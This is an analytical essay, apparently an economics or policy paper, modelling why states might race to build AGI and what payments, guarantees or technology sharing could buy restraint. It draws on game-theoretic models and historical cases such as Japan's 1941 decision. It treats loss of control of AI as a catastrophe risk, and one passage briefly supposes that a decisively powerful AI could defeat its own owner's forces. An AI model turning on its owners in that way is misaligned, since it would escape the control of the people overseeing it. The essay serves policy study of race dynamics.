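A leader who expects a 40% share has an 8% chance of survival. A gamble with even odds of a 25% or a 55% share has the same average but raises the chance of survival to 38%, so the leader should take it. A leader who expects a 60% share should refuse an equally wide gamble, because it would lower the chance of survival from 92% to 62%. Goemans and Fey use the model to explain why Germany's leaders, desperate for better peace terms, began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 even though they expected it to bring the United States into the war. Leaders losing an AI race could have the same reason to gamble.

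If security is measured as the probability of survival, diminishing returns to security must come from the way arms, alliances or technology produce survival. A country's first army may deter most invaders, while its tenth adds little. But military spending can also have increasing returns. *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions* (Hoag, 1967) examines this possibility. For example, a country with only one missile submarine has none at sea whenever it is in port, but four are enough to keep one on patrol at all times. AGI may be an extreme case of increasing returns if an unfinished system gives no protection and a finished one gives a great deal.

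A lasting reduction in risk complicates matters further because it brings benefits every year. The formula for the value of a ruler's time in office also works for a country's independence, with the yearly risk of conquest in place of the risk of losing power. At a discount rate of 1%, cutting the risk of conquest from 4% to 3% adds 5 years to the value, while cutting it from 1% to zero adds 50. By this measure, each percentage point of safety is worth more than the one before.

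The table supposes that each extra 1% of national income spent on defence halves the yearly risk.

| Extra defence spending | Yearly risk of conquest | Value of independence | Gain from the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 20 years | |
| 1% of income | 2% | 33 years | 13 years |
| 2% | 1% | 50 years | 17 years |
| 3% | 0.5% | 67 years | 17 years |
| 4% | 0.25% | 80 years | 13 years |
| 5% | 0.125% | 89 years | 9 years |
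| 6% | 0.06% | 94 years | 5 years |

The gains shrink only when the risk is well below the discount rate. For a more patient state with a discount rate of 0.1%, the sixth step adds about 171 years, more than any of the first five. So a state can be much safer than its neighbours and still have good reason to want more safety, though its possible gain is limited, as a ruler's is.

Wealth can also increase the demand for safety. In Jones's model with γ = 2, doubling Americans' incomes would raise the value of a year of life from six years' consumption to 13. If people considered conquest as bad as death, doubling their income would more than double the share they would give up to avoid a small risk of conquest. A payment that made a country richer could therefore increase its desire for whatever protection AGI might offer.

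People may also place special value on eliminating a risk entirely. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, they value cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to zero far more than cutting it from 20% to 10%. Brooks suggests that this might explain the neorealist focus on worst cases. If leaders think this way, advocates of AGI could win them over by promising complete safety, while leaders would value a foreign guarantee that leaves a 1% risk much less than its reduction in risk justifies.

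### Measuring states' attitudes to risk

In *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002) tried to measure how willing states were to take risks, using countries involved in Europe between 1816 and 1992. They found that democracies were more risk-averse than other states, and that countries moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks than countries with stable governments. If this is right, established democracies might accept less in return for giving up the AGI gamble.

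But Weitsman and Shambaugh's finding relies on an indicator devised by Bueno de Mesquita. The indicator adds up how much other states would expect to gain from attacking a country, given its present policies, and compares this total with the lowest and highest totals the country could have produced by choosing differently. A country close to the lowest total counts as risk-averse. O'Neill objects that a country might be there by luck, or because its policies were attractive for other reasons. A democracy with friendly neighbours could look cautious even if its leaders enjoyed taking risks. The finding may still show that democracies choose less dangerous policies, but it is weak evidence of how they would value a gamble on AGI.

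Historical case studies have a similar problem. Researchers often call a leader risk-seeking for choosing an uncertain course over a safe one, but even a cautious leader will do this if the uncertain course offers enough. O'Neill adds that researchers tend to pick decisions that turned out badly. They might study John F. Kennedy's support for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 but not his blockade during the missile crisis of 1962, which was also dangerous but worked.

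O'Neill thinks comparing two decision-makers is more meaningful. If both face the same choice, the one who demands a higher chance of success before gambling is more risk-averse, and no scale is needed. Psychologists have used such questions to compare students and business executives. O'Neill reports that people are fairly consistent within a type of danger, such as physical or financial risk. Someone who is careful with money may be reckless with other risks. A government's record with budgets or trade may therefore reveal little about how it would respond to a threat to its survival.

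Paul Huth and two colleagues classed states as risk-averse if they avoided choices with unclear probabilities. O'Neill points out that this is ambiguity aversion, and that several experiments found no correlation between it and risk aversion. The distinction matters for AGI because nobody knows the odds. A government might accept a known 5% chance of disaster but refuse a gamble whose chance of disaster could be anywhere between 1% and 50%. It might also distrust a treaty because it could not be sure how likely its rivals were to cheat.

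## When relative power makes the next gain worth more

Once a state is certain to survive, further gains can't make it any safer. But if its survival depends on beating a rival, its next advance in AI may be worth more to it than the last one. A small advance can decide the contest when the two are level, but it does little for a state that is already far ahead.

Roussel and colleagues put this into a formula. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. If a state leads its rival in capability by Δ, its chance of winning is

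P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ sets how far luck can make up for a lead. Plotted against Δ, this logistic function makes an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The table uses σ = 0.1.

| Lead over the rival | Chance of winning | Gain from a further 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 5% | 7 points |
| −0.2 | 12% | 15 points |
| −0.1 | 27% | 23 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 0.1 | 73% | 15 points |
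| 0.2 | 88% | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 95% | 3 points |

The slope of the curve is P(1 − P)/σ, which is 2.5 at parity and 0.45 at a lead of 0.3. A very small gain is therefore worth about five and a half times as much to a state level with its rival as to one that leads by 0.3.

Returns diminish for a state that is ahead, as one would expect with a goal that saturates, but they increase for a state that is behind, which gives it a reason to gamble. If it stays 0.3 behind, it has a 5% chance of winning. A gamble with equal odds of drawing level or falling to 0.6 behind would raise its chance of winning to 25%.

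Capability has no natural unit, so O'Neill's objection to arbitrary scales applies to the exact shape of this curve. But the chance of winning is a probability however analysts measure the lead, and a government can still ask how much pausing for a year would change that chance.

### Four strategic worlds

Each state in the model chooses whether to race or pause. A state that races while its rival pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two start level. But a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states.

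A safe win scores 1, a safe loss scores 1 − W, and a catastrophe scores −C, where W is the winner's advantage. A safe loser scores 0 if W is 1 and the same as a safe winner if W is 0. The table gives a state's average score when it is level with its rival, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
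| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If C is 4, the state should do whatever it expects its rival to do, and they call this world Trust. If C is 10, the state should pause whatever its rival does, and they call this world Safe Harmony. The boundaries between the three worlds are at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9.

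The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. A state with a lead of 0.3 should pause however low C is, because it would still have an 82% chance of beating a rival that raced. The laggard should race unless C is above 3.9, because racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

States in the Trust world can need very different levels of confidence that a rival will pause before they should pause themselves. A state should be at least 79% sure if C is 2, but only 31% sure if C is 4. Inspections that provide enough assurance when C is 4 could easily provide too little when C is 2.

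Lowering the winner's advantage, W, from 1 to 0.7 moves the two boundaries from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, and at W = 0 neither state would race. In this model, states race because of the gap between winning and losing, and the size of the prize does not matter by itself. If superintelligence made both winner and loser a thousand times richer, as Drexler hopes, the gap and the reason to race would both shrink.

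Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. At σ = 0.2, a state that races against a pausing rival has a 68% chance of winning instead of 82%, and the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

In this model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence later, and does so safely. If the states are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of being the one to build it. The results therefore support a delay better than a permanent ban, under which neither state could win.

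Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see C as high. They cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. But a government's view of W matters as much. Rendall and colleagues quote the American president, Donald Trump, whose claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies a W close to 1.

### Security that never levels off

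In the logistic model, a large enough lead leaves almost nothing more to gain. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a different assumption. They give each state the security utility

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. If ψ is 1, utility is simply the gap between the two states. Each unit of capability adds 1 to utility whether the state is behind, level or far ahead, so it never has enough. A chance of limitless capability would again be worth more than any finite offer, as a chance of limitless money is at γ = 0.

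Catalini and colleagues describe the outcome as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Their formula implies only that each state does better by defecting. If both states give up 10 units of capability, each loses 10 and gains 10ψ, so both are better off only if ψ is above 1. At lower values, restraint benefits both only because it makes AI safer, which the formula leaves out. Catalini and colleagues explain that a state faces the danger of domination immediately and the danger of misaligned AI only later.

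A linear formula suits a government that wants supremacy for its own sake. It is hard to defend for a government that wants to be safe, because a state that can already defeat any attack gains little from more power. But if a government does not know how large a lead would keep it safe, the difference between the two models narrows, and the government may behave much like one that wants supremacy. At σ = 0.2, a small gain is worth only 1.7 times as much at parity as at a lead of 0.3, so that stretch of the curve is much closer to a straight line.

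Other models of the race do not depend on any particular curve. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, all of which make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

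The summary of Root's paper doesn't mention diminishing returns, and adding them would not change the paper's opening result. A state's best choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma depends only on how it ranks the four outcomes, and a state that prefers 5% growth to 3% will still prefer it even if the extra growth is worth very little. Diminishing returns start to matter when a choice involves chance, as it does once the model includes existential risk.

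### Racing towards an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which supplied the simple averaging rule described earlier, contains a stranger result about competition. V, π and D again stand for the prize, the chance of success and the cost of catastrophe, and the first state to deploy also pays a development cost, I. If the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are

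Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from catastrophe, D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that I is 1, D is 10 and the chance of success is 50%. Each state will try to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive average payoff only if the prize is worth more than 12. The paper calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, so both try to lead. Raising D to 100 leaves the lower boundary at 2 but moves the upper one to 102, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the states and widens the range in which they race towards an expected loss.

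The model assumes states are risk-neutral, but diminishing returns would not remove the incentive to race. If catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad for leader and follower, it cancels out of the comparison between leading and following under any utility function. A state with bounded utility would still race if it preferred winning to losing by enough to outweigh the other drawbacks of racing.

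A state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. In the example, suppose it puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40%. Deploying first then cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 1, the whole cost of development. The state would race even if AGI had no economic value, and a greater fear of catastrophe would only strengthen its reason to deploy first.

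All of this depends on the rival deploying if the state does not. If both could reliably hold back, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than losing 3 or 5. The paper treats the rival's acceleration as given because it models a race that is already under way. It contrasts this with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that an agreement is much easier to reach early.

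The paper's remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives a share S, the value at which states start to pre-empt each other rises to I/[(1 − 2S)π]. In the example, a share of five-elevenths (about 45.5%) raises it from 2 to 22, the value at which deployment would benefit the two states taken together. With an equal split, neither state has any reason to go first. Inspections alone might not be enough, because a state that learned its rival was about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

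Companies can face a similar trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Whether winning is decisive

How much a state fears losing depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes to include the ability to keep that advantage indefinitely. W is close to 1 if the first state to build AGI would gain such an advantage, and much lower if it would only be a little stronger for a while.

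*Against racing to AGI* argues that being first may not be enough. Suppose AI improves through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The steep part of the S-curve would then lie far from parity. If a lead of 15 levels gave an even chance of domination, and σ were 2 levels, the fifteenth level of lead would add 12 percentage points to that chance, while the first would add less than 0.05 points. Two states with roughly equal AI would therefore have little to fear from each other's next step.

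The paper also gives reasons to doubt that anyone could build such a lead. Security experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state, so a rival could steal the leading system. The rival could also train its own system on the leader's outputs, sabotage the project or fire missiles at the data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead might grow too fast for a rival to close it by theft, but people would also be more likely to lose control of the AI. The paper presents these points as inconclusive.

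It sums up the argument by changing the scores in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state originally gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. The dangers of a race lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, but a state with any doubt about its rival would still race, because racing scores higher than holding back if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore relies on the paper's further claims that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

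Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give the first state a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing more dangerous. Such an advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished. Preventing spies from stealing the technology would make it harder for the rival to keep up, but would also give it more reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* likewise warns that adversaries might accept a risk of nuclear war to protect their sovereignty.

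A decisive advantage also makes losing control of the AI worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too. Its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to leave every rival behind before they could react, and that would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states care about survival above all and consider total defeat as bad as extinction, but such states may still choose a dangerous gamble. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. Building gives a 90% chance of survival and holding back gives 80%, so the United States builds. The prospect of wealth plays no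 part in this choice. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would make holding back the better option.

They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This threshold is so low because the illustration assumes that mutual restraint is five times as good as winning the race alone. In the earlier examples, which used Roussel and colleagues' payoff formula, the thresholds were much higher (31% at C = 4 and 79% at C = 2) because winning is worth more there relative to mutual restraint.

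States have less reason to race if the winner's advantage is small, and racing is more dangerous if the advantage is huge. Both criticisms therefore favour restraint, but only if governments accept the whole argument. A government that believes AGI would be decisive, easy to control and safe from attack has a strong reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps is more hopeful, arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between great powers more stable.

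### Leaders who are already losing

In Goemans and Fey's model, losing leaders have the same reason to gamble as a country that is behind. George Downs and David Rocke called one form of this problem "gambling for resurrection" in a 1994 article on leaders at war. A leader who expects to lose office anyway has little more to lose personally if the war goes worse, but might stay in office if it goes better. Managers of failing banks are tempted to make reckless loans with other people's money for the same reason.

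For a leader whose country is losing an AI race, the choice might look like this:

- Accept the rival's lead: 10% chance of staying in office, and the country is safe.
- Rush out an unsafe system: 30% chance of staying in office, and a 70% chance of national disaster.

A leader who cares only about office will rush. One with an 80% chance of surviving without the gamble will not.

A leader's choice also depends on what happens after losing office. Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), argued that democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their office, while harsh dictators can often use repression to survive a modest defeat. Leaders of regimes in between risk prison, exile or death even after a small loss, so they keep fighting in the hope of winning. In the example, suppose staying in office is worth 1, a safe retirement is worth r, and a leader whose gamble fails gets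 0. Accepting the rival's lead is worth 0.1 + 0.9r and the gamble is worth 0.3, so the leader should accept if r is above 0.22. A credible promise of a safe retirement could therefore do more to persuade the leader to accept than a payment to the treasury.

In 1941, Japan's government chose to gamble on war with the United States rather than accept decline. That July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, and its navy had enough in reserve for about two years. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China. Its leaders knew that the American economy was several times larger than their own and that new American warships would soon leave their navy far behind. The chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano,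 compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without an operation but might be saved by a dangerous one.

Historians disagree about what this shows. Scott Sagan argued in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that Japan's leaders were not irrational, because they were choosing between two very bad options while their position got worse every month. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) placed more emphasis on domestic politics, in which the army and navy each wanted their own expansion and no one could make them give it up. Sagan's account explains the timing well, and Snyder's helps to explain why leaving China seemed intolerable even though it would have harmed Japan far less than the war did.

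Gambling for resurrection is a weaker explanation, because a leader could leave office without starting a war, as Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe did in October 1941. Still, Japanese politicians had reason to fear for their lives, since young officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and a finance minister in 1936. Under any of these explanations, American pressure made the gamble more attractive by making the alternative worse. Cutting off a rival's supply of advanced computer chips could have the same effect if the rival expected to fall permanently behind.

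Prospect theory offers another explanation: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to gamble to avoid a loss. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble. In 1997, Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte applied the theory to Japan's 1941 decision to go to war. The theory may well describe how Japan's leaders felt, but they could have reached the same decision by calculating their supplies of oil and warships, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right. The reference point is also hard to know in advance. A country that has never led in AI may see a rival's AGI as a loss of safety or only as a missed gain.

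### When fear sets the price

A government can compare fear and hope by scoring outcomes on one scale. In Jones's model with γ = 2, death scores 0, an American's present life scores 6 and limitless wealth scores 7. Suppose the government uses these scores and counts defeat by a rival as half as bad as death, giving defeat a score of 3. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the rival continues in both cases.

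| Outcome | Score | If the state races | If it stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitless wealth | 7 | 40% | 0% |
| No change | 6 | 30% | 40% |
| Defeat by the rival | 3 | 20% | 50% |
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Average score | | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Racing scores 1.3 points higher than stopping alone. Hope of wealth contributes 0.4, from a 40% chance of gaining one point. Fear of defeat contributes 0.9, because stopping alone makes a three-point loss 30 percentage points more likely. The risk of extinction cancels out, as it does in the suicide region. With these scores, fear matters more than hope whenever stopping alone raises the chance of defeat by more than about 13 percentage points. A larger prize cannot change this, because the score for wealth is already at its maximum.

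If the rival stops too, nothing changes and the state scores 6, which is better than racing. It would therefore accept a reliable agreement without any payment, and even an imperfect one if the chance of the rival secretly continuing was below about 38%. Better inspections would be worth more to this state than a larger payment.

With logarithmic utility, the payment a state would want for stopping depends more on its hope of gain than on its fear of defeat. A thousandfold rise in income would add 6.9 points to the present score of 6, so a 40% chance of it would be worth 2.8 points, three times as much as the fear of defeat. Racing would score about 7.6, and the state would want a large payment to stop even if its rival stopped too.

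Evidence on how much competition adds to the pace of AI development comes mainly from models of companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why AI laboratories race, which are that each wants to beat the others and that each bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative model, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. The desire to beat the others explains 65% of the extra danger from racing if full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

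In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down does not slow the others, because each still gains as much as before from speeding up. States are not companies, and a state might slow down if a rival did. But if governments behave like these laboratories, paying one to stop would leave the rest racing, and the one that stopped would have more to fear than before.

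## Why a finite value may still have no cash price

A state that stops building AI while its rivals continue gives up protection as well as possible wealth. Foreigners who want it to stop can offer money more easily than protection. The state can then be like the woman who needed a kidney and would not sell her raffle ticket for any sum. Diminishing returns make this more likely because they reduce the value of a payment as well as the value of the wealth that AGI might bring.

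Suppose that a state cares about surviving as an independent country and about its income. It scores each option as

s × (7 − 1/y),

where s is its probability of survival and y is its income as a multiple of the present level. Destruction and conquest both score 0. The part in brackets is the utility function that Jones fitted to Americans at γ = 2. It describes people, not states, so it serves only as an illustration, but it has a convenient ceiling: present income scores 6 and limitless wealth scores 7.

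AGI has a 50% chance of bringing limitless wealth and otherwise leaves income unchanged. A state that pursues it and survives therefore has an average utility of 6.5. If p is the chance of surviving with AGI and q is the chance of surviving without it, a payment that raises income to y makes up for the gamble when

q × (7 − 1/y) = 6.5p, or 1/y = 7 − 6.5p/q.

### Four prices

If the state has a 95% chance of survival either way, p/q is 1 and 1/y is 0.5, so it needs its income doubled. A state that cares only about income has the same price, because the chance of survival multiplies both sides and cancels.

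Now suppose that forgoing AGI lowers the chance of survival to 90%. Then 6.5 × 0.95/0.90 is 6.86, which leaves 0.139 for 1/y, and the state needs about 7.2 times its present income. Lowering the chance of survival by five percentage points has raised the yearly payment from one times national income to 6.2 times.

If forgoing AGI lowers the probability of survival to 85%, no sum of money can compensate a state for doing so. The gamble has an expected value of 0.95 × 6.5 = 6.175, while restraint with unlimited wealth would have one of 0.85 × 7 = 5.95.

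Finally, suppose AGI is the greater danger, with an 85% chance of survival if the state pursues it and 95% if it does not. The gamble scores 5.525 and restraint at present income scores 5.7, so the state would choose restraint without being paid. It would give up about 16% of its income to avoid the gamble.

The price rises very steeply before it disappears. In the table, the state always has a 95% chance of survival with AGI.

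| Survival without AGI | Income needed | Yearly payment, in present national incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 92% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 89% | 16 | 15 |
| 88.5% | 44 | 43 |
| 88% | no income is enough | none |

A finite compensation price exists only if restraint with limitless money would score more than the gamble. In this example that means 7q > 6.5p, so the chance of survival without AGI must be more than about 93% of the chance with it. For any utility function with a ceiling, the condition is

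q × (highest possible utility of income) > p × (average utility of income with AGI).

The gamble has a finite value in all of these cases, but money can bring a state without AGI's protection up to that value in only some of them.

The size of the economic prize has little effect on whether a cash price exists. If AGI brought no extra income, the condition would be 7q > 6p. A state whose chance of survival would fall from 95% to 81% would refuse any sum, because even limitless money would raise its utility only from 6 to 7, which cannot make up for losing more than a seventh of its chance of survival.

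Smaller losses of safety can also prevent a deal. As calculated earlier, a state with a 10% chance of enormous wealth from AGI would need a payment of 11% of its national income to forgo it. If forgoing AGI also lowers the state's chance of survival from 95% to 94%, the payment rises to 20%, and at 93% it rises to 30%. A group of rich countries might agree to pay 11% but not 30%.

Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The formula shows how they could do so without being reckless. Officials who thought their country had an 80% chance of survival without AGI would turn down unlimited money to give up AGI as long as the chance that AGI destroyed the country was below 14%.

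These results assume that money is worth nothing to a conquered country and that conquest is as bad as death. If conquest scores 3, as in the earlier comparison of hope and fear, the state whose survival would fall from 95% to 85% has a cash price again, about 11 times its present income. If the danger of pursuing AGI is extinction but the danger of forgoing it is only conquest, the price falls to 3.8 times present income. So a cash offer is most likely to fail with governments that see defeat as being as bad as death, which is how Katzke and Futerman describe states in general.

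### Offering safety instead

A security guarantee raises a state's score by improving its chance of survival without AGI, which money cannot do. If a guarantee raises that chance from 85% to 95%, a state that would have refused every sum will now stop if its income doubles. If the guarantee raises the chance to 99%, the same state will stop for a payment of 31% of national income.

Safety also has a ceiling, because the chance of survival cannot exceed 100%. Even complete safety at present income scores only 6, less than the gamble's 6.175, so the state would still want 21% of its national income as well. If the state had only a 10% chance of great wealth, the gamble would score about 5.8, and a guarantee that raised its chance of survival without AGI to at least 97% would be enough for it to stop without payment.

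An ally's promise to defend the state may not protect it, because an ally without AGI might be unable to keep the promise against a rival that has it. Stopping the rival from getting AGI removes the danger. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that neither country has reason to hold back unless it is fairly sure the other is held back too, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could give them that assurance without trust.

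In the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues, each state does best to copy its rival. A state therefore needs no payment to pause if its rival pauses too. If the rival races, someone would have to compensate the state for what it loses by pausing. For evenly matched states with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, that loss is 0.19, almost a fifth of the value of a safe win.

The rival's restraint lowers the state's price most when the rival will hold back only if the state does. If refusing the deal would restart the race, the state compares a 99% chance of survival under the deal with a 95% chance if it pursues AGI, and asks for 31% of national income. If the rival would stop regardless, and this raised the state's chance of surviving its own AGI project to 98%, the state would ask for 77%, because the rival's restraint would also make the gamble safer.

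An offer of medical technology can also work where cash cannot, at least for a government that cares about its citizens' lives. Jones's results on mortality showed that the ceiling on income does not apply to longer life. Suppose the payers offer medicine that makes lives a tenth longer, and so makes survival worth a tenth more. The state with 85% survival without AGI now has a price, about 2.5 times its present income. But if successful AGI would bring the same medicine, the price is about 25 times its present income. The offer therefore works much better if the state could not expect the medicine from its own AGI, or could not expect it as soon.

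### Richer and poorer states

A given sum is worth more to a poor state than to a rich one, but so is the wealth from AGI. The table compares a state with the income used so far to a state half as rich, whose present income scores 5 instead of 6. Payments are per person, in multiples of the richer state's income per person.

| Survival with AGI | Survival without AGI | Payment to the richer state | Payment to the poorer state |
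|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 85% | no sum is enough | 2.9 |
| 85% | 95% | none needed | 0.1 |

Whenever the richer state wants a payment, the poorer one will accept a smaller payment, and it will take money for a loss of safety that the richer state would not accept at any price. But when AGI is the greater danger, only the poorer state still wants a payment. China's income per person is much lower than that of the United States, so if the two countries judged the dangers alike, China would be easier to compensate but also more likely to need compensation.

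Generous payments gradually become less effective, because a state that has grown rich has less use for the next one. If a new threat appeared after ten years, money might no longer persuade a government that had once accepted it.

### If money never saturates

With logarithmic utility, Jones's function for Americans is 6 + ln y. It has no ceiling, so a chance of limitless wealth would again be worth more than any payment. To get finite answers, suppose AGI offers an even chance of a thousandfold rise in income. A state that survives with AGI then has an average utility of 9.45, and the payment must satisfy

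q × (6 + ln y) = 9.45p.

The table gives the income each state would need.

| Survival with AGI | Survival without AGI | γ = 2 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 2.0 | 32 |
| 95% | 90% | 7.2 | 53 |
| 95% | 85% | no income is enough | 96 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.84 | 12 |

A state with logarithmic utility always has a price if the prize is finite, because enough money can make up for any loss of safety short of certain destruction. But that price may be meaningless in practice. If the chance of survival without AGI were only 50%, the state would want about 157,000 times its present income to forgo AGI. In the last row, a state with γ = 2 would give up some income to avoid AGI, while the logarithmic state would want 12 times its income to forgo it.

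The comparison changes when wealth is less likely. If AGI offers a 10% chance of a thousandfold rise in income and safety is equal either way, a state with logarithmic utility would need its income doubled to forgo it, while one with γ = 2 would need only 11% more. But if forgoing AGI lowers the chance of survival from 95% to 85%, the logarithmic state needs 4.4 times its present income and the state with γ = 2 needs 5.5 times. Strongly diminishing returns therefore reduce the payment needed by a state that mainly wants wealth, but increase it for one that mainly fears losing safety. To estimate what a government would charge, we need to know both γ and how much safety it thinks it would lose.

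### Whether the payments would continue

So far, the state has believed that the money would arrive every year. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines whether that belief is justified. It models a leader and a laggard in AI. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may lead to a discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has the same chance of being a breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner benefits in every later period and the loser is harmed. Until then, a state gains twice as much from a discovery that its rival lacks as from one that they share.

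The leader wants the laggard to stop, since this guarantees victory and means fewer accidents. A lump sum would not ensure this, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research. With yearly payments, the leader's lead grows while the laggard stands still, so the leader has less to fear from a renewed race and will pay less to prevent one. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even if unpaid, and the leader can then stop paying.

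Suppose the leader pays the laggard not to race, but the payments will end once the leader is four discoveries ahead. When the lead reaches three, the laggard knows one more discovery will end the payments, so it resumes racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and sees no point in paying once it is two ahead. The laggard foresees that too, so the two never make a deal.

Sharing technology can avoid this. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume the race from a position no worse than before. Until then, the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and avoids accidents because the leader has already tested what it shares.

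Even in this model, money is sometimes the better choice. Stafford and Trager find cases in which only payments can prevent a race, and they note that the growing gap between leader and laggard makes the laggard less likely to rejoin the race after an unexpected event. When ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off, technology works where payments fail. Quick discoveries let the laggard predict when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, a leader one step from stopping its payments may still keep paying for a long time.

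Sharing also works only if the lead is the right size. In one of their examples, the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning, and a deal is possible only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. If the harm only equals the benefit, no deal is possible at any lead, because the leader does not fear a race enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier.

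*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers stopped and American ones continued at the same pace, the lead would grow to 19 months within a year. Nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries a month of lead corresponds to, so we can't tell whether the present gap is the right size. But if a deal paid China to stop alone, China's threat to resume could weaken quickly as the American lead grew.

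Stafford and Trager measure everything in one unit, so in principle enough money could always make up for losing. Payments fail in their model because the laggard does not believe they will last. In the two-good example, payments can fail even if the state is sure they will last. A state that fears conquest would face both problems under any deal that let the leader go on to build AGI. Sharing older technology would solve only the problem of belief.

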